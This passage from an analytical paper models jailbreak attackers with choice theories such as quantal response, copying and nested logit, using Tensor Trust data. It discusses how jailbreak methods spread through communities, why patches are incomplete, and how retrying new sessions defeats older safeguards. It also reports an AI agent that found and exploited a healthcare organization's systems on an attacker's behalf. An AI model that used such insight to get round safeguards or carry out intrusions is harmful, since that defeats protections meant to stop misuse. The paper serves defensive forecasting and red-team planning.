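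| Prospect theory | One method, unless the analyst adds noise | Safe methods chosen over better risky ones | Depends on the risk of each method | Matters if a win or loss moves the reference point |
| Rational learner | Many methods at first, fewer later | Only those that bring useful information | A longer search before giving up | Matters while the odds are unknown |
| Payoff-biased copying | Concentrated on methods seen to work | Repeats of lucky successes | Small, unless success becomes easier to see | Strong, including other people's luck |

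Quantal response and SUQR differ more here than in Guards and Treasures. If every method leads to the same answer, the reward adds the same amount to every SUQR score and cancels out. In the example, doubling the reward to 20 points lowers the share of new prompts from 24% to 14% under quantal response but leaves it unchanged under SUQR.

No one has tested either prediction. Yu and colleagues paid everyone the same in their jailbreak experiment, and the prize contests did not vary the reward at random. The main claim of quantal response, that people make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more, is also untested among jailbreakers, because a failed attempt in these settings wastes little more than time.

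Tensor Trust comes closest to supplying the data. Players usually picked a victim from a list of about ten accounts with similar balances, which resembles a security game with ten targets. But the records Chen and colleagues describe contain the attacks and not the list each player saw, so an analyst would have to reconstruct the options players passed over.

### Failed attempts and rational search

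The strongest argument for noisy-choice models is that jailbreakers try many different methods, whereas an informed, perfectly rational attacker would settle on one.

The high failure rate is much weaker evidence of noisy choice. If the best available method works 5% of the time, an attacker who always chooses it still fails 95% of the time. A failed attempt is a mistake only if the attacker passed over a better method, and an analyst can't tell whether he did without knowing what else he could have tried.

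Even choosing a method that is less likely to work on the next attempt can be rational for an attacker who is still learning. Suppose an attacker tries to break into one account after another with a prompt that works 10% of the time, and then thinks of a new prompt. There is a 5% chance that the new prompt works 80% of the time, and otherwise it never works. Its chance of success on the next attempt is therefore only 4%, but if it succeeds, he can use it for all his later attempts. If he has at least four attempts left, trying the new prompt first gives him more successes on average. An analyst who looked at each attempt separately would count this choice as an error and estimate λ too low.

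Rational learning and noise should produce different patterns over time. A learner narrows his search as he finds out what works, and he experiments more when he has many attempts ahead. A logit attacker with a fixed λ and fixed payoffs keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. Nobody seems to have checked jailbreak records for these patterns. Most jailbreakers are probably not ideal learners. Few of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had a system for recording what they had tried, which makes careful updating seem unlikely.

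### Copying and luck

Plain quantal response has more trouble explaining how attackers react to results. Chen and colleagues compared Tensor Trust players who had received the same attack text. Players whose defenses had failed against it were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse it than players whose defenses had held, even after the researchers adjusted for the player's own defense and for who had sent the text. If each text had a fixed utility and players chose noisily among them, the outcome of one attack would not affect whether a player reused the text.

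This result fits payoff-biased copying, but it also fits unbiased rational learning. A success is good evidence that a text works well, so a rational player would copy successes and ignore failures. Suppose one text in ten works half the time and the rest work 3% of the time, which gives an average close to the game's 7.9% success rate. After seeing a text succeed once, a rational player should estimate a 34% chance that it will work again. If he had seen it fail once instead, he should estimate less than 6%.

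Quantal response can also account for the finding if the analyst assumes that the attacker chooses noisily among methods based on what he has learned so far about their success rates, rather than on the true rates. SHARP, the model of the poaching game, is similar in that past success makes a cell more appealing. A quantal response model with learning would very likely fit jailbreak data better than plain quantal response. It could also fit many more patterns, so a good fit to old data would be weaker evidence for it.

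Copying can't explain every attack, because someone has to write the texts that others copy. In 61% of cases, the player who received a text attacked nobody in the following week. The figures imply that players who did attack reused about a quarter of the texts that had beaten them. Most attacks in the game used wording that nobody had submitted before.

### Near-identical prompts

A prompt can be worded in many ways, and the logit formula's prediction depends on how many versions the analyst lists. In the worked example, a logit attacker wrote a new prompt 24% of the time when the list held one known prompt and one new one. If the analyst lists ten possible new prompts, each as good as the first, the share of new prompts rises to 76%. This is close to the 74.5% of original texts in Tensor Trust, but the match doesn't support the model, because nobody knows how many unwritten prompts there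 are.

The cause is independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property behind the red and blue buses. Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, treat it as a failing of quantal response in security games and propose a nested version. Their attacker first picks a group of similar options and then an option within it. If Wₙ is the sum of the exponential terms in group n, he picks that group with a probability proportional to

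Wₙ^σ

where σ lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 this is ordinary quantal response, and lower values reduce the advantage of a group that merely contains many options.

The correction can be large. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, Chen and colleagues counted 271,378 distinct attack texts in Tensor Trust. They sorted these by similar wording into 121,226 families, the largest of which has 1,667 texts. If all the texts have equal value, ordinary quantal response predicts 1,667 times as many attacks from that family as from a family with one text. The nested model, with σ = 0.5 for both families, predicts about 41 times as many.

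These figures depend on how the analyst groups the prompts. A looser standard of similarity gives 98,695 families, and a stricter one gives 163,976. A research assistant compared pairs of texts that only the looser standard grouped together, and 73% of the pairs used the same technique. In Mai and Sinha's model, lowering σ also makes the attacker's choice between groups less sensitive to what they are worth, until at zero the attacker picks every group equally often. Mai and Sinha tested their method in simulation, so we don't yet know whether real attackers choose in two steps.

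### From noisy individuals to an accurate group

All these models describe one person at a time, but the damage from a jailbreak often depends on what a whole community can do. Imagine 1,000 methods, only one of which works, and 1,000 attackers who each pick one at random. Every one of them is a logit attacker with λ = 0 and a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

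Suppose that one of 1,000 jailbreak methods works and that each attacker independently tries one at random. The chance that at least one attacker finds the working method is 63% with 1,000 attackers and 99% with 5,000. In a quantal response model, a higher λ makes an attacker more likely to choose the option with the higher payoff. If the working method were worth 1 point and the rest nothing, a lone attacker would need a λ of about 7.4 to have a 63% chance of finding it on his first try.

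Once the finder posts the method, everyone else can use it. In the next round the group behaves as if each member were perfectly rational and knew the odds, although none of them calculated anything. An analyst would estimate λ at zero from the first round alone and near infinity from the second alone. The estimate changes because the members learned a method from one person who found it by luck, not because they became better at choosing.

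Noise can help the search because it makes attackers try different methods. If all 1,000 attackers had the same wrong idea about the best method and acted on it without error, they would all fail. Novices' varied attempts therefore have a value to the group that their individual success rates do not measure.

Yu and colleagues applied similar reasoning to individuals. They scored each participant by their best answer across all attempts, because an attacker's gain usually depends on the most detailed answer he gets, not the average. For people who share their prompts, the relevant score is the score of the best answer any of them gets.

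### Where the arithmetic can fail

The figures of 63% and 99% assume that attackers search independently, that a working method exists, and that whoever finds it tells the others. The table relaxes these assumptions while keeping each attacker's average chance of finding a method at 0.1%.

| Assumption | Chance that the group gets a working method, 1,000 attackers | 5,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
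| Everyone searches independently and shares | 63% | 99% |
| Attackers work in groups of ten, and each group tries one method | 10% | 39% |
| A finder shares one time in five | 18% | 63% |
| Only one attacker in twenty has any chance, and that chance is 2% | 64% | 99% |
| An even chance that nothing works; otherwise each has a 0.2% chance | 43% | 50% |

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Most of the self-described experts in Yu and colleagues' study began from well-known jailbreaks, so a thousand such people might try only a few dozen different ideas. The last row of the table contains a deeper problem. If the defense may have no weakness within reach, adding attackers can't raise the group's chance of success above the chance that such a weakness exists. Anyone who combines small probabilities to reach 99% is assuming that one does.

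Yu and colleagues found that some novices failed on every attempt, while the most advanced participants succeeded with several different approaches. Even if only a small group of experts finds jailbreaks, the total chance of finding one is about the same as before, but the community depends more on those experts. If half of the 50 capable attackers in the table's fourth row lost interest, the chance would fall from 64% to 40%, whereas losing 25 average attackers from the first row would hardly change it.

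Secrecy slows a community down, but in this simple model having enough attackers makes up for it. Some people keep methods private, as one Discord group did, but someone who finds a method can still use it without sharing it.

Patching limits how long a discovery is useful. If a group needs 30 days on average to find a method, and the company blocks it 10 days after it spreads, the group has a working method a quarter of the time. A patch may also be incomplete. In Chen and colleagues' pooled records, the exact text that had beaten Tensor Trust players' defenses still worked 36% of the time after the players repaired them, down from 86%. A company's engineers may do better than players of an online game. But an attacker who needs only one answer can get it in the 10 days before the patch.

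### Forecasting misuse and planning for the worst

The best model depends on what the defender has to decide. Suppose 1,000 attackers make one attempt each. Of these, 900 use a popular prompt that works 2% of the time, one uses an obscure prompt that works 90% of the time, and the other 99 use prompts that never work. A company that expects these habits to continue should block the popular prompt, which causes 18 of the roughly 19 expected successes. But if all 1,000 attackers adopt the obscure prompt, it will cause about 900 successes.

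A noisy-choice model with copying is a sensible starting point for predicting ordinary misuse, such as how many accounts will get around a filter next week. A model of perfectly rational attackers would predict that everyone already uses the obscure prompt, which is badly wrong. A prompt's recent popularity may predict its use nearly as well as any formula, just as a simple rule based on past finds compared well with some of the poaching models.

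When a single success could be disastrous, the company should plan for an attacker who uses the best method anyone could find, however careless the typical user is. It doesn't know what that method is, so it has to search, for instance by paying outsiders to attack the model. A search can establish only a minimum for how vulnerable the model is. Large groups can help here too, because a thousand varied testers are more likely to find the weakness than a few experts who think alike, but they have to report it to the company before anyone else posts it.

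In simulations of computer networks, Rahman and colleagues found that plans for a noisy attacker held up well when the attacker's true λ differed from the assumed value. That result covers a single attack by someone who does not learn and whose errors are independent across targets. They acknowledge these limits, and that they borrowed their λ values from experiments on physical security. For a defender without data, they suggest a low λ against scanners and opportunists, a high one against targeted operators, and 5 as a default. This advice could mislead in a jailbreak community, because opportunists who copy a proven prompt may achieve what a skilled operator would.

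### Attackers who use AI agents

Estimates of λ come from people who looked at a few options and picked one. Attackers increasingly leave such choices to AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the tools tried to exploit all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The agency said the attacks exploited known weaknesses, and that fast automated attacks leave plenty of traces for defenders to follow.

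These are attacks on computer networks, but some include jailbreaking because the attacker must first get a model to help. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the safeguards of older models are easy to overcome, and that in the worst case an attacker can "just start a new session and try, try again."

The choice formula is less useful when attackers can easily repeat their attempts. If a logit attacker picks a method 1% of the time and makes one attempt, that method is a minor worry. If an agent draws 500 times from the same probabilities, it has a 99% chance of trying the method at least once. λ then mainly affects the order in which attacks arrive. Skipping the arithmetic to save effort was also a likely source of noise among online workers paid a cent per point, and an agent has no need to do that.

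Agents may search less independently than people do. A thousand copies of one model, given the same instructions, could keep trying the same few ideas, like the groups of ten in the table. Researchers would have to measure how much the attempts overlap for each model and each way of prompting it.

People still make some of the choices. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Besides choosing the target, the attacker would decide when to stop and what risk of arrest to accept. Parameters fitted to people might apply to those decisions, but there is little reason to expect them to describe the agent's choice of technique.

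### A test that could decide

An experiment could separate the rival explanations if researchers controlled the success rates. Participants might try to get a harmless codeword from a simulated chatbot, choosing one of eight ready-made methods on each attempt. The researchers would fix each method's success rate in advance instead of relying on a live model, and would state the reward and the cost of each attempt. They would then know which choices were mistakes and how much each one reduced the expected payoff.

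The most informative step would be to show the true success rates to half the participants, chosen at random. Someone who knows that a method works 20% of the time learns nothing about it from seeing it work once, so a rational learner with this information should choose the best method every time, regardless of recent results. If these participants still spread their attempts across methods, noise is a better explanation than exploration. If they still favor a method that has just succeeded, they are repeating it even though its success taught them nothing new.

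Other changes would test the remaining predictions. Doubling the reward would distinguish quantal response from SUQR. Splitting one method into five versions with nearly the same wording would test independence of irrelevant alternatives. Varying the penalty for a blocked attempt would show whether people avoid large mistakes more than small ones, and whether they weigh losses more heavily than gains, as prospect theory predicts.

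To keep flexible models from winning just because they are flexible, the researchers should fit each model to some participants and some menus of methods, then score it on other participants facing new menus. The score would be the probability the model assigned to the choices people made. Besides the models in the table, the comparison should include nested quantal response, a version of quantal response with learned beliefs, and a simple rule that predicts people will choose whatever was popular in the last round.

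In a second stage, some groups would share their results while others stayed isolated. Each model would have to predict what individuals choose, how soon a group finds a working method, and how many members then adopt it. Finally, the researchers could use each model to choose which methods to block and count the jailbreaks that still succeed, because in the smuggling experiments the model with the best predictions often did not give the best defense.
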